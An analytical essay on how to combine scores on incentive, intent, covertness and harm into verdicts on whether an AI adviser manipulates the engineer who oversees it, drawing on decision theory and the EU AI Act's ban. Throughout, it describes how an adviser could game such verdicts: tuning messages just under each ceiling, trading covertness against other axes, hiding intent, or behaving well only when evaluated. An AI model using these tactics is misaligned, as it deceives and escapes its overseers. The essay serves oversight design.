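# Non-compensatory decision rules for judging whether an AI manipulates its overseers

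## What a manipulation verdict is and how an adviser can game it

A decision rule is non-compensatory when good results on other criteria cannot make up for a bad result on one. For example, a candidate who runs a red light usually fails a driving test, however well they park. The alternative is to add up points, so that strength on one criterion can offset weakness on another. This choice matters in AI safety when deciding whether an AI system has manipulated the people who supervise it. Researchers tend to break manipulation into several components. Once each component has a score, someone has to turn the scores into a decision, and a system under pressure to pass can exploit the method they use.

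Suppose a company lets an AI system run part of its computer network, but an engineer has to approve the larger changes. The system, or *adviser*, writes a recommendation, and the engineer accepts or refuses it. She is the *overseer*, a person who evaluates, approves or corrects an AI system. The adviser's recommendations should change her mind fairly often, since otherwise there would be little point in reading them. The company needs to catch the ones that change her mind by illegitimate means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason. The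 *manipulation verdict* is the decision, computed from scores, to clear a piece of influence or flag it.

Such a verdict becomes a target as soon as the adviser's training depends on it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, describe a simulated robotic arm that was trained through human feedback to pick up a ball. It learned instead to hold its hand where it blocked the camera's view of the ball, which gave a false impression of success. An adviser can do something similar with words, through *influence gaming*. It shapes its influence so that it is judged non-manipulative while the effect on the overseer remains. An adviser that gets a lower score for harm because its advice has stopped doing harm isn't gaming the verdict. If training rewards messages that are judged non-manipulative, manipulative messages that escape detection will become more common, whether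 or not anything inside the system represents the overseer as someone to fool.

### The four axes

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four recurring concepts in earlier definitions of manipulation, mostly of humans by humans: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Each can serve as an *axis*, a dimension of influence, scored here from 0 to 1, with higher scores more suspect.

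An **incentive** to influence people exists if doing so raises the reward that the system receives in training. Many language models learn from human labelers who approve or reject their answers, so training rewards whatever wins approval. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may include an authoritative tone, which can lead a labeler to approve a wrong answer. A formal test uses a causal diagram of the training set-up. The incentive exists if some path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the person's behaviour. A system can have an incentive and never act on it, because it had too little training or settled into some other behaviour.

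**Intent** is meant to identify the systems that reliably act on it. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition concerns patterns of behaviour, and Carroll and colleagues explicitly make no claim about machine minds. An adviser that mentions a deadline once, by chance, has no intent to pressure anyone. An adviser that brings up the deadline whenever the engineer hesitates, and switches to flattery when the deadline stops working, very much seems to have that intent.

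**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A form that arrives with the adviser's preferred option already ticked is covert if the engineer doesn't notice that the tick influences her choice. Some experimental evidence suggests that awareness matters. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. About half saw notices during the conversation that named the model's tactics and its hidden incentive, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective. The notices also explained how each tactic might be working on the reader, so this large reduction reflects the combined effect of disclosure and explanation.

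**Harm** is the extent to which the influence leaves people worse off. Under one counterfactual definition that Carroll and colleagues review, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. An adviser that talks the engineer into switching off a backup she later needs has harmed her in this sense. Influence can be sneaky without causing such harm. Making organ donation the default on a form greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to change defaults, and many would call the result good. Akbulut and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of harm. On their account, manipulation always does *process harm*, because it subverts a person's own deliberation, and may or may not do *outcome harm*. A hidden nudge towards a sensible decision therefore scores near zero on harm if the axis measures outcomes, and much higher if it measures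 process.

Carroll and colleagues discuss the difficulties with each of the four but leave open which ones a definition of manipulation should require. Incentives can't be necessary, because a randomly initialized system could manipulate somebody by chance. Without intent, the definition is too broad, because it would cover a system that did something covert and harmful once while trying actions at random. Including intent means measuring it, and nobody agrees on how. Requiring harm means judging which changes in a person's beliefs are bad for her, which quickly becomes political.

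Covertness comes closest to a requirement. They think it "seems likely to be a prerequisite", because a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. Guilt trips give reason to doubt this argument. As Franklin and colleagues point out, the target may see what is going on and give in anyway.

They also quote a definition that uses only incentive, intent and covertness, not harm, and credit it to the research behind the four axes. By contrast, the European Parliament's draft AI Act of June 2023 banned manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

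### Adding the scores up, or refusing to

A list of axes does not settle how to combine them. The obvious method is a weighted sum: multiply each score by a weight, add the results, and flag the message if the total exceeds a cut-off. With scores *s* and weights *w*, the total is

*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃ + *w*₄*s*₄.

People often use sums of this kind to rank things on several criteria. *A totally non-compensatory multi-criteria method for evaluating and improving level of satisfaction* (2025), a paper about airport terminals, gives the formula and its well-known consequence, which is that high performance on one criterion makes up for low performance on another. A *compensatory rule* is any rule that allows this. An adviser can game such a rule through a *cross-axis trade-off*, which offsets a high score on one axis with low scores on others.

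Compensation is often harmless, and sometimes people want it. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices such as country rankings, accepts it for purely economic indicators. But if an analyst decides that economic growth cannot make up for a loss of social cohesion, the handbook recommends a non-compensatory method instead of adding scores. Similarly, anyone who thinks a harmless outcome cannot make up for hidden influence has a reason not to add those scores together.

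Under a *non-compensatory rule*, some bad scores cannot be offset by good scores elsewhere. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017) gives the example of a buyer who sorts cars into average, good and excellent by setting separate standards for cost, acceleration, braking and road holding. One car costs €15,335, which meets the standard for excellent on price, but it takes 30.2 seconds to reach 100 km/h, when a good car may take at most 30, and its braking scores 2 against a required 2.2. A lower price would not bring either of those results up to standard.

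The formal literature is stricter. Fishburn (1976), in *Noncompensatory Preferences*, defined a preference as non-compensatory if the choice between two options depends only on which attributes favour each option, not by how much. If one message is less covert and another less harmful, their ranking has to be the same whether the gap in covertness is 0.01 or 0.9. A ceiling on covertness does not fit that definition, because the size of the score decides whether the message breaches it. Later work loosened and varied the idea, and *Some remarks on the notion of compensation in MCDM* (multi-criteria decision making) alone proposes four definitions. *PEJWAK* (2026), a paper on combining criteria, takes an approach that is more useful for manipulation verdicts, treating compensation as a matter of which trades a rule allows, at which stage and under what restrictions.

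Any rule can go wrong in two ways. A *missed manipulation* is a manipulative message that the verdict clears, which leaves the overseer with a decision that is not quite her own and a false assurance that she was not manipulated. A *false alarm* is legitimate persuasion that the verdict flags. False alarms can also do harm, because people may not act on a legitimate warning once it has been flagged, and Smith and colleagues caution that badly calibrated alerts can make people too sceptical of AI-mediated information in general. How often each error occurs is an empirical question.

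### Three messages

Three messages from the adviser to the engineer show how the choice of rule affects the verdict. The scores are invented. Real scores would be much less reliable. When two members of Smith's team labeled manipulative tactics in 100 replies, they agreed only moderately, and a language-model classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

Message A is a hidden nudge. The adviser lists its preferred option first, already ticked, and describes the others in slightly duller language. The harm score here measures outcomes, so it is low because the preferred option is reasonable, but covertness is very high.

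Message B combines a selective summary, some time pressure, and a true statement chosen to mislead. An example of such a statement, from Carroll and colleagues, is telling someone about real plane crashes because you don't want them to board a plane. Training has adjusted the message until it scores 0.59 on every axis.

Message C is an honest, urgent safety warning in which the adviser tells the engineer that the backup has failed, shows her the log, and urges her to stop the update tonight. It hides nothing and harms nobody, but it scores 0.7 on incentive because the adviser earns reward when she heeds it, and 0.7 on intent because it is plainly meant to change what she does.

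This example treats A and B as manipulation and C as legitimate. One rule flags a message if the equal-weight mean of its four axis scores is above 0.5. The other flags a message if its score on any axis is above 0.6, which is the *ceiling*, or highest score allowed, for each axis.

| Message | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Mean | Verdict by mean | Verdict by ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
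| A, hidden nudge | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | clear | flag |
| B, tuned to the ceilings | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | flag | clear |
| C, honest warning | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.375 | clear | flag |

The two rules disagree about every message. The mean misses A because three low scores offset the covertness score, but it judges B and C correctly. The ceilings flag A because nothing can offset the 0.9, but they miss B and wrongly flag C. The mean is therefore right about two messages and the ceilings about one, but this is no argument for the mean, because the scores are invented and different ones would change which rule does better.

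Under the mean, message A would still clear if it scored 1.0 on covertness, because its total would be 0.425, below the cut-off of 0.5. With four equal weights, a single axis can add at most 0.25 to the total, so covertness alone can't reach the cut-off. In general, when the other scores are zero, an axis with weight *w* must score *c*/*w* to reach a cut-off *c*. Here that is 0.5/0.25 = 2, on a scale that stops at 1. Equal weighting is still a choice of weights, as the OECD handbook points out, even though it can look neutral.

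Raising the weight on covertness to 0.7 and lowering the others to 0.1 each makes all three verdicts correct, with totals of 0.70 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.18 for C. But the lower weights let through influence that is open, deliberate and maximally harmful. A message with the worst possible scores on incentive, intent and harm, and 0.2 on covertness, now totals 0.44 and clears.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, makes trades harder but still allows them. Low numbers pull it down sharply, so applying it directly to suspicion scores lowers A's result to 0.30 and makes the nudge look more innocent than before. If we first subtract each score from 1, so that high means innocent, and flag any result below 0.5, then A gets 0.46, B 0.41 and C 0.53, which again gives the right verdict each time. But an adviser could still get A cleared by lowering its incentive and intent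 scores from 0.3 to 0.1, which would raise the result to 0.52 even with covertness left at 0.9.

Only the ceilings rule it out altogether, and they also passed B and flagged C. Two questions remain about any non-compensatory rule. The first is whether it stops the trade-offs or only leads advisers to game it by staying just inside each limit. The second is how it affects honest persuasion, in which an adviser with good reasons to change the overseer's mind openly tries to do so.

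## Whether one breach condemns or every element must be proved

The ceilings rule flagged message A, the hidden nudge, because a single score was too high. Criminal law usually does the opposite and acquits if a single element is missing. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella by mistake hasn't stolen it, however valuable it is, because theft requires dishonesty as well as taking. Both kinds of rule are called "non-compensatory" because one axis can settle the verdict regardless of the others. But they settle it in opposite directions, so a company that asks for a non-compensatory test without specifying which kind could get nearly the reverse of what it wanted.

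### Two rules in mirror image

Suppose each axis *i* has a line *t*ᵢ, and let *B*ᵢ mean that the score on that axis is above the line (*s*ᵢ > *t*ᵢ). Write ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not". The *any-breach rule* is then

flag ⇔ *B*₁ ∨ *B*₂ ∨ *B*₃ ∨ *B*₄

clear ⇔ ¬*B*₁ ∧ ¬*B*₂ ∧ ¬*B*₃ ∧ ¬*B*₄

and the *all-elements rule* is

flag ⇔ *B*₁ ∧ *B*₂ ∧ *B*₃ ∧ *B*₄

clear ⇔ ¬*B*₁ ∨ ¬*B*₂ ∨ ¬*B*₃ ∨ ¬*B*₄.

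In each pair, the second line follows from the first by De Morgan's laws, because denying "at least one" means asserting "none", and denying "all" means asserting that at least one is missing.

Exchanging "flag" and "clear" turns each rule into the other. Suppose we mark each axis "flag" if its score is above the line and "clear" if not. The any-breach rule flags the message if at least one axis is marked "flag". Exchanging the two words throughout gives the all-elements rule, which clears the message if at least one axis is marked "clear".

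Strictly, the earlier definition of a non-compensatory rule, that some bad scores cannot be offset by good scores elsewhere, fits only the any-breach rule. Under the all-elements rule, no bad score can offset a good one, so one score under the line clears an adviser who has the worst possible scores on the other three axes. This is the most generous cross-axis trade-off possible for the adviser.

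When all the axes share the same line, the any-breach rule looks only at the highest score and the all-elements rule only at the lowest. With a line at 0.6, the three messages from the adviser to the engineer come out like this:

| Message | Highest score | Lowest score | Any-breach rule | All-elements rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hidden nudge | 0.9 | 0.1 | flag | clear |
| B, tuned to the ceilings | 0.59 | 0.59 | clear | clear |
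| C, honest warning | 0.7 | 0.05 | flag | clear |

The any-breach rule gives the same verdicts as the earlier ceilings rule. The all-elements rule clears every message, which is right for C but wrong for A and B. Flagging messages that breach some minimum number of lines doesn't solve the problem, because A, the nudge, breaches one line and C, the honest warning, breaches two. Any minimum that flags A therefore also flags C.

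With a common line of 0.08, the all-elements rule correctly flags A and B and clears C. But the verdict on A then depends on distinguishing a harm score of 0.10 from one of 0.08, and nobody can measure harm that finely. No common line makes the any-breach rule correct in all three cases, because C's highest score is above B's.

### What an adviser has to do to escape

Suppose a message scores 0.9 on each of four axes, and the adviser can bring any score below 0.6, but doing so makes the engineer less likely to agree, by 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points respectively. To pass the any-breach rule, the adviser must lower all four scores, which loses 50 points if the losses add up. To pass the all-elements rule, it needs only the reduction with the smallest loss, 5 points. In general, if *c*ᵢ is the loss from getting under line *i*, the adviser loses the sum of the *c*ᵢ over all breached axes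 under the any-breach rule, and the smallest *c*ᵢ under the all-elements rule. Real losses won't add up so neatly, since one change can lower several scores at once, but the sum is usually much larger than the minimum.

The easiest element to evade is quite likely the one that is measured worst. Intent is a good candidate, since nobody agrees on how to measure it. An adviser that varied its tactics from one message to the next might show no pattern that a judge could identify as planning, even though each message influenced the engineer as much as before. Under the all-elements rule, it would then avoid a finding of manipulation.

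Adding a fifth axis creates another way for the adviser to be condemned under the any-breach rule, but another way for it to be cleared under the all-elements rule. A cautious designer who adds a requirement to an all-elements rule may therefore make the test weaker.

### The EU's ban as an all-elements rule

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires every element to be proved. It prohibits companies from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. The prohibition applies only if the distortion appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably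 likely to cause significant harm.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break this into four cumulative conditions: the marketing or use of a system, the technique, the distortion of behaviour, and the harm. They also require a plausible causal link running from the technique through the distorted behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis of the bans, counts that link as a fifth condition. Treating the impaired decision as an element of its own, the structure is

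prohibited ⇔ use ∧ (subliminal ∨ manipulative ∨ deceptive) ∧ (objective ∨ effect) ∧ impaired decision ∧ significant harm ∧ causal link.

Each "and" gives a provider another way out, and each "or" closes one.

The elements only partly match the four axes. Incentive doesn't appear. Covertness matters but isn't strictly required, because the ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, which could include a guilt trip. Intent appears only as one of two alternatives. Harm is required, but it need not fall on the person manipulated. If the adviser misleads the engineer and the company's customers suffer, their losses count.

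The ban may apply to an adviser that manipulates its overseers if significant harm is reasonably likely. The European Commission warns that an AI system may learn manipulative techniques, whatever its provider intends, because these can "game" training based on human feedback. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that detects when it is under evaluation, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards.

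However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, as the opening post of the same Future of Privacy Forum series explains. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover manipulation of the people who rate answers during training. The engineer's adviser is different, because the Commission treats in-house deployment as putting a system into service. The Forum finds the boundary between exempt development and putting a system into service unclear.

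Message A would almost certainly fall outside the ban. Its technique is hidden, but following it leads to a reasonable choice, and the Commission says the ban does not cover manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. One of its examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel discomfort and stress, but the long-term benefit to their health outweighs these. This reasoning is compensatory within one element, even though the rule allows no trade-offs between elements. Whether harm counts as significant also depends on several factors taken together, including its severity, scale and reversibility and the vulnerability of the people affected.

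Message B is harder to judge. The Commission notes that accurate information can still mislead if its presentation distorts a decision, so the truth of the statement is no defence. But the distortion must be substantial and the harm significant, so a provider only needs to show that one of these conditions is not met.

Message C is what the Commission calls lawful persuasion. On its account, persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, as long as it is transparent, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate it. Advertising isn't inherently manipulative, and neither is an alert that tells a drowsy driver to rest. A language-learning system may even use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. Message C would be lawful even if stopping the update turned out to be an expensive mistake, because harm alone is not enough for the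 ban to apply.

### Whether the ban requires intent

The European Commission treats intent to distort behaviour as sufficient but not necessary. "Purposefully manipulative" sounds like a requirement of intent, but "the objective, or the effect" makes intent optional. The Commission takes "purposefully manipulative" to cover techniques that objectively aim to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, even if no human intended this. The relevant objective can be one that the system itself pursues. The Commission also applies "purposefully" only to manipulative techniques, although grammatically the word could apply to deceptive ones as well.

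The Future of Privacy Forum agrees that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. It notes that the original proposal covered only systems meant to modify behaviour, and that the final text added those that merely have this effect.

The guidelines also support a narrower reading. A system whose manipulative behaviour is incidental does not count as using purposefully manipulative techniques, provided the company has taken appropriate preventive measures. The Commission treats a chatbot's accidental falsehoods similarly if the company has warned users and built in safeguards. It also considers whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. None of this requires intent, but a careful company can avoid a finding of breach where a careless one would not. That looks to me more like a negligence standard than a pure test of effects.

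 The guidelines are not binding in any case, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

The answer affects how easy the rule is to game. As long as "effect" remains an alternative to "objective", an adviser cannot be cleared just because it scores low on intent. If courts came to require intent, an adviser whose planning nobody could prove would be cleared, however strongly it distorted the engineer's judgment.

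### How high the bar should be

The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the cumulative conditions set a high threshold and that some are highly subjective. It singles out the idea that a technique might influence how people form values and opinions, which an authority would struggle to establish. Having to prove every condition also lowers the chance of success. If an authority had an 80% chance of proving each of technique, distortion, harm and causal link, and these chances were independent, it would have a 41% chance of proving all four. Evidence for one often supports another, so the true figure would probably be higher, but still below 80%.

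The Commission replies that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because breaches carry the Act's largest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If fines of that size regularly hit lawful persuasion, companies would have good reason to remove honest warnings along with manipulative ones.

This is a good argument about fines, but it doesn't show that the manipulation left outside the ban is acceptable. Other laws cover some of it. EU consumer law, for example, prohibits misleading and aggressive commercial practices without requiring significant harm. But it protects consumers, and an engineer approving changes to her employer's network isn't acting as one. A hidden nudge aimed at her could easily fall outside both the ban and consumer law.

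Lawmakers can also choose a shorter list of elements. Two further bans under Article 5 took effect on 2 December 2026, covering AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider is liable if the system is intended to generate such material, or if its safeguards are inadequate and the output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible. The test does not require separate proof of significant harm, presumably because the material is objectionable enough in itself. Manipulation is harder to treat this way because so much of it resembles ordinary persuasion.

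No authority is known to have enforced Article 5(1)(a) as of early December 2026. Authorities have had the power to do so since 2 August 2025, but early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum noted that none had announced any regulatory action on prohibited practices. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission first used its investigatory powers under the Act in August 2026, in a case about model safety and copyright. There is at least one private claim, a German case described in MediaLaws' *TikTok and X faces class action suit*, in which a Dutch foundation alleges that TikTok's addictive design violates the ban on manipulative systems. The lack of public enforcement might mean that the bar is too high, but authorities have had only sixteen months to act, and responsibility is divided among many national authorities.

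### Penalties, blocks and referrals

The all-elements rule suits a penalty because a wrongful fine does serious damage, and an authority that investigates after the event has time to gather evidence on each element. Some manipulators go unpunished under this rule, which is easier to accept if other safeguards exist.

The any-breach rule suits referrals, where a second person reviews the message. One alarming score is enough reason to look more closely, and a mistaken referral mainly wastes the reviewer's time.

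Blocking a message is a harder case because the block has to come before the overseer acts. There may be no harm to prove at that point, so waiting for proof of every element would defeat the purpose. The any-breach rule is better if the overseer's decision can wait and the adviser can rewrite its message more openly. Message C can't wait, because the engineer needs to stop the update tonight. When an urgent warning contains a breach, a reviewer should check it immediately, and the message should stay visible in the meantime.

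A company can apply both rules to the same scores, using the one-breach rule to select messages for review and the all-elements rule to decide which to penalize. Any message the all-elements rule flags also breaches at least one line, so it would be reviewed too. With the line at 0.6, messages A and C would go to a reviewer and none of the three would lead to a penalty. Message B would not be reviewed, because neither rule flags it.

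Lowering the adviser's reward after every "flag" is a penalty, but it needs different treatment from a fine. The main reason for demanding every element is to protect people and companies from undeserved punishment, which hardly applies to a model in training. The all-elements rule would reward the adviser for lowering whichever score is easiest to lower and leaving the rest of its manipulation intact. The any-breach rule at least puts pressure on all four axes, but the adviser may also learn to stop sending warnings like C.

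## A separate ceiling on each axis

Suppose there are only two axes, covertness and harm. Every message is then a point on a square, with covertness along the bottom and harm up the side, and each rule clears a region of that square. Ceilings of 0.6 on both axes clear a smaller square in the bottom-left corner. A mean cut at 0.5 clears the triangle below the diagonal from (1, 0) to (0, 1). An adviser on that diagonal can add 0.1 of covertness for every 0.1 of harm it removes without changing its mean score. But the ceilings exclude any message that scores 0.61 on covertness, even if its harm score is zero.

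With four axes, the small square becomes a four-dimensional box, and the diagonal becomes a slanted plane on which the four scores add up to 2. Each side of the box limits a single score, so a message that exceeds one limit fails regardless of its other three scores. The plane limits only the sum, so a completely covert and maximally harmful message still passes if it scores 0 on incentive and intent, for a total of exactly 2.

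A ceiling of 0.6 on each of the four axes clears 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the possible score combinations. The mean cut clears half of them, because replacing every score *s* with 1 − *s* turns each total below 2 into one above 2. Real messages would cluster in some regions and leave others empty, so neither figure predicts how many messages a rule would clear.

The box is much smaller, but it still contains points that the mean cut rules out. Its far corner, with 0.6 on every axis, has a mean of 0.6. The box excludes every such point only if the ceilings average no more than 0.5. Equal ceilings would have to fall to 0.5, and the box would then clear only 6.25% of the space. The covertness ceiling could instead be set at 0.2 and the rest left at 0.6, but that box would clear only 4.3%. Ceilings of 0.5 flag message B, which scores 0.59 on every axis, but they also flag a message that scores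 0.51 on one axis and 0 on the other three.

### Scores that add up below the ceilings

When every axis has the same ceiling, the verdict depends only on the highest score, so message B would get the same verdict if three of its four scores dropped to zero. The rule therefore treats a message with one moderately suspicious feature the same as a message that combines a selective summary, time pressure and a true but misleading statement. The same problem can arise across a series of messages, since each can stay under every ceiling.

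There are rules in between. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a paper on scoring general intelligence, uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For four suspicion scores the formula is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + *s*₃ᵖ + *s*₄ᵖ) / 4)^(1/*p*).

At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as *p* grows it approaches the highest score. The paper deals with capabilities, where high scores are good, so it lowers *p* to approach the lowest score. It describes that extreme as too sparse to be practical, because the result changes only when the weakest domain improves.

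With *p* = 3, message A (the hidden nudge) gets 0.581, B gets 0.590 and C (the honest warning) gets 0.556. A cut-off of 0.57 would give the right verdict on all three, but the gaps are tiny, and the same trade that made the geometric mean fail is possible here. Lowering A's incentive and intent scores to 0.1 reduces its result to 0.568, which is below the cut-off, so the rule would no longer flag the nudge as manipulation.

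### How the axes combine into damage

Whether it matters that ceilings ignore accumulation depends on how the four axes produce damage. Here are three possibilities.

| If damage equals | A, hidden nudge | B, tuned to the ceilings | C, honest warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| the highest score | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| the mean score | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.375 |
| covertness × harm | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.0025 |

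The view that the worst axis drives the damage is plausible only for covertness and harm. If it is right, A is worse than B and ceilings fit well. Someone might hold this view because they think hidden influence wrongs the engineer regardless of how her decision turns out. But the view also makes C worse than B, which can't be right if C is legitimate. C's high scores are on incentive and intent, and neither does any damage by itself.

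Alternatively, covertness might matter mainly because it stops the engineer from noticing and correcting a harmful recommendation. If so, covertness multiplies harm, and B does almost four times as much damage as A. Yet ceilings of 0.6 clear B and flag A.

Lower ceilings could limit this kind of damage, but they would also reject some acceptable messages. To guarantee that covertness times harm never exceeds 0.1, equal ceilings on the two axes must fall to √0.1, or about 0.32. Message A would then far exceed the covertness ceiling, even though its product is only 0.09. The messages with a product below 0.1 lie under a curve that neither a box nor a plane follows closely.

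In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) address a similar problem for audits of AI agents. They grade an audit from 0 (worst) to 3 (best) on three axes: who controls the auditor, how far the auditor avoids sharing components such as the underlying model with the system it audits, and how hard the evidence is to alter. In their model, one bad axis can ruin an audit because the chance of exposing a fault is the product of three terms: the chance that the auditor catches the fault, the chance that the auditor reports it, and a factor that is zero if the evidence isn't trustworthy enough to show it.

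They then compared several ways of aggregating the grades, using all 64 possible combinations of grades. They checked each result against how well the audit does on the type of fault it handles worst. After they put everything on a common scale, the mean rated the audit too highly in 92.2% of combinations, the lowest grade in 26.6%, and the product of the grades in 15.6%. But the lowest grade and the mean were almost equally good at ranking the audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander also chose the model's parameters rather than measuring them, so these percentages describe the model, not real audits.

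Multiplying the axes has opposite implications for audits and manipulation. An audit needs all its protections, and a zero on one axis makes it worthless, so a minimum standard on each axis makes sense. If a message's damage is its covertness times its harm, a zero on either axis means it does no damage, which favours the all-elements rule.

Fixed minimums sometimes reject the better option, even for audits. In the model, an internal team that uses a different AI model and has strong evidence gets grades of 1, 3 and 3, and exposes 51.6% of the faults it handles worst. An audit with a 2 on every axis exposes 45.8%. A minimum of 2 on every axis would therefore reject the internal team and accept the weaker audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a surplus on one axis can make up for a shortfall on another in their model, which a fixed threshold does not allow.

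### Ceilings plus a cap on the total

The obvious repair is to keep the ceilings and add a limit on the total:

flag ⇔ some *s*ᵢ > 0.6, or (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄)/4 > 0.5.

This rule catches A through its covertness score and B through its mean. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule of the same form for software that reads invoices and bank statements. The software qualifies for automatic use only if its overall score is high enough and its error rate on each critical item, such as an amount or a minus sign, is low enough.

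Lonkar also proves that a weighted average alone can't enforce a minimum on a critical dimension. With four equally weighted dimensions, a system that scores 0 on the critical one and 1 on the other three averages 0.75, which beats a system that scores 0.7 on all four. The same construction works for any set of positive weights. Lonkar concludes that an average may be used to rank systems that have already met the critical standards but shouldn't be used to decide whether they meet them.

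The cap cuts off the corner of the box where all four scores are near their ceilings. Let *u*ᵢ = 0.6 − *s*ᵢ be the distance below each ceiling. The total exceeds 2 when the four distances add up to less than 0.4, a region with a volume of 0.4⁴/4!, or about 0.001. The cap therefore removes about 0.1% of the whole space and 0.8% of the box. This would hardly matter for messages scattered at random, but it matters for an adviser trained to exert as much influence as the ceilings allow, because its messages would probably end up in that corner.

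If each of the four axes has a ceiling of 0.6, a cap on the mean of 0.6 or more never flags anything new, and a cap of 0.15 or less makes the ceilings redundant. Between those values, a low score on one axis can again offset higher scores on the others, but only up to their ceilings. Under a cap of 0.5, for example, an adviser can score 0.6 on three axes if it keeps the fourth at or below 0.2.

The cap also needs a common scale, which separate ceilings do not. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on interpreting AI test results, separates the question of whether a given difference in score means the same on each component from the question of whether a gain on one component may offset a failure on another. Ceilings avoid the first question because a designer can stretch the harm scale and move the harm ceiling with it without changing any verdict. With a mean, stretching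 the scale can change a verdict. If it raised A's harm score from 0.1 to 0.55 without changing the order of any two messages, A's mean would rise from 0.40 to 0.51 and cross the cut-off.

Message C remains a problem because it is still flagged. Its mean of 0.375 is well below the cap, but it breaches the ceilings on incentive and intent. Adding a second reason to flag messages cannot clear one that the first reason already flags.

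Dropping the ceilings on incentive and intent while keeping those on covertness and harm would clear C. With the cap still in place, all three verdicts would then be right. This seems the better design if incentive and intent do no damage on their own, but it would also clear a deliberate, half-hidden message with 0.9 on intent, 0.5 on incentive, 0.59 on covertness and 0 on harm, with a mean just under 0.5.

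Scoring errors also affect ceilings more than averages. If an innocent message has a 5% chance of wrongly breaching each of four ceilings, and the errors are independent, its chance of being flagged is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a geometric mean instead of a strict minimum, partly because one badly calibrated component can dominate a decision based on the minimum. Lonkar accepts strict limits but tests the upper end of each error rate's plausible range, not the best estimate. Doing the same with manipulation scores would miss fewer real breaches but flag more innocent messages.

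### The case for ceilings in AI assessment

Several recent proposals use separate minimum standards, or *gates*, to decide whether an AI system is fit for use. Most of the support for them comes from argument and analogy.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes licensing each use of an AI system only if it meets a threshold on each of five axes: risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. The paper argues mainly by analogy with other dangerous technologies. Regulators can ground a mechanically sound aircraft because its documentation is deficient, and they can refuse an effective medical device because it lacks adequate monitoring. The proposal permits weighted sums for low-risk administrative uses.

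Saparning also argues that gates make the assessment harder to game, since a system can't compensate for weak human control with high accuracy. This is true of trades between axes, but it doesn't show that developers will stop tuning systems to barely pass each threshold, which is the weakness that message B exploits. Saparning's other safeguards against this include thresholds that regulators can tighten and checks on the underlying evidence. The paper offers no experiments or data on whether any of this works.

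*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing the advice language models give in industrial settings, has a rule that applies more directly to persuasive advisers: a good rationale can't override a failed safety check, because a convincing explanation can accompany an unsafe action. The framework also keeps the separate results visible, because two systems can have the same total score and fail in different ways.

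*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) reports test data on a readiness index from ProofAgent.ai, the company Bousetouane is affiliated with. The index takes the geometric mean of four scores, then caps the result below the level needed for release if the system has a disqualifying defect. The test covered twelve configurations of AI agents, eight of which failed a separate set of challenges. The paper measures how well each scoring method separates the two groups using AUC. If each failing configuration is paired with each passing one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the failing one scored lower, with ties counting half. It was 0.94 for a plain average, 0.97 for the index without the cap and 0.98 with it.

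These figures are very weak evidence for gating. In the paper's own table, the scores before and after the cap are identical for all twelve configurations, because every configuration with a disqualifying defect already scored too low for the cap to matter. The cap therefore can't have improved the ranking. When recalculated from the same table, the plain average and the geometric mean differ on only one of the 32 pairs, which the average puts in the wrong order and the geometric mean ties.

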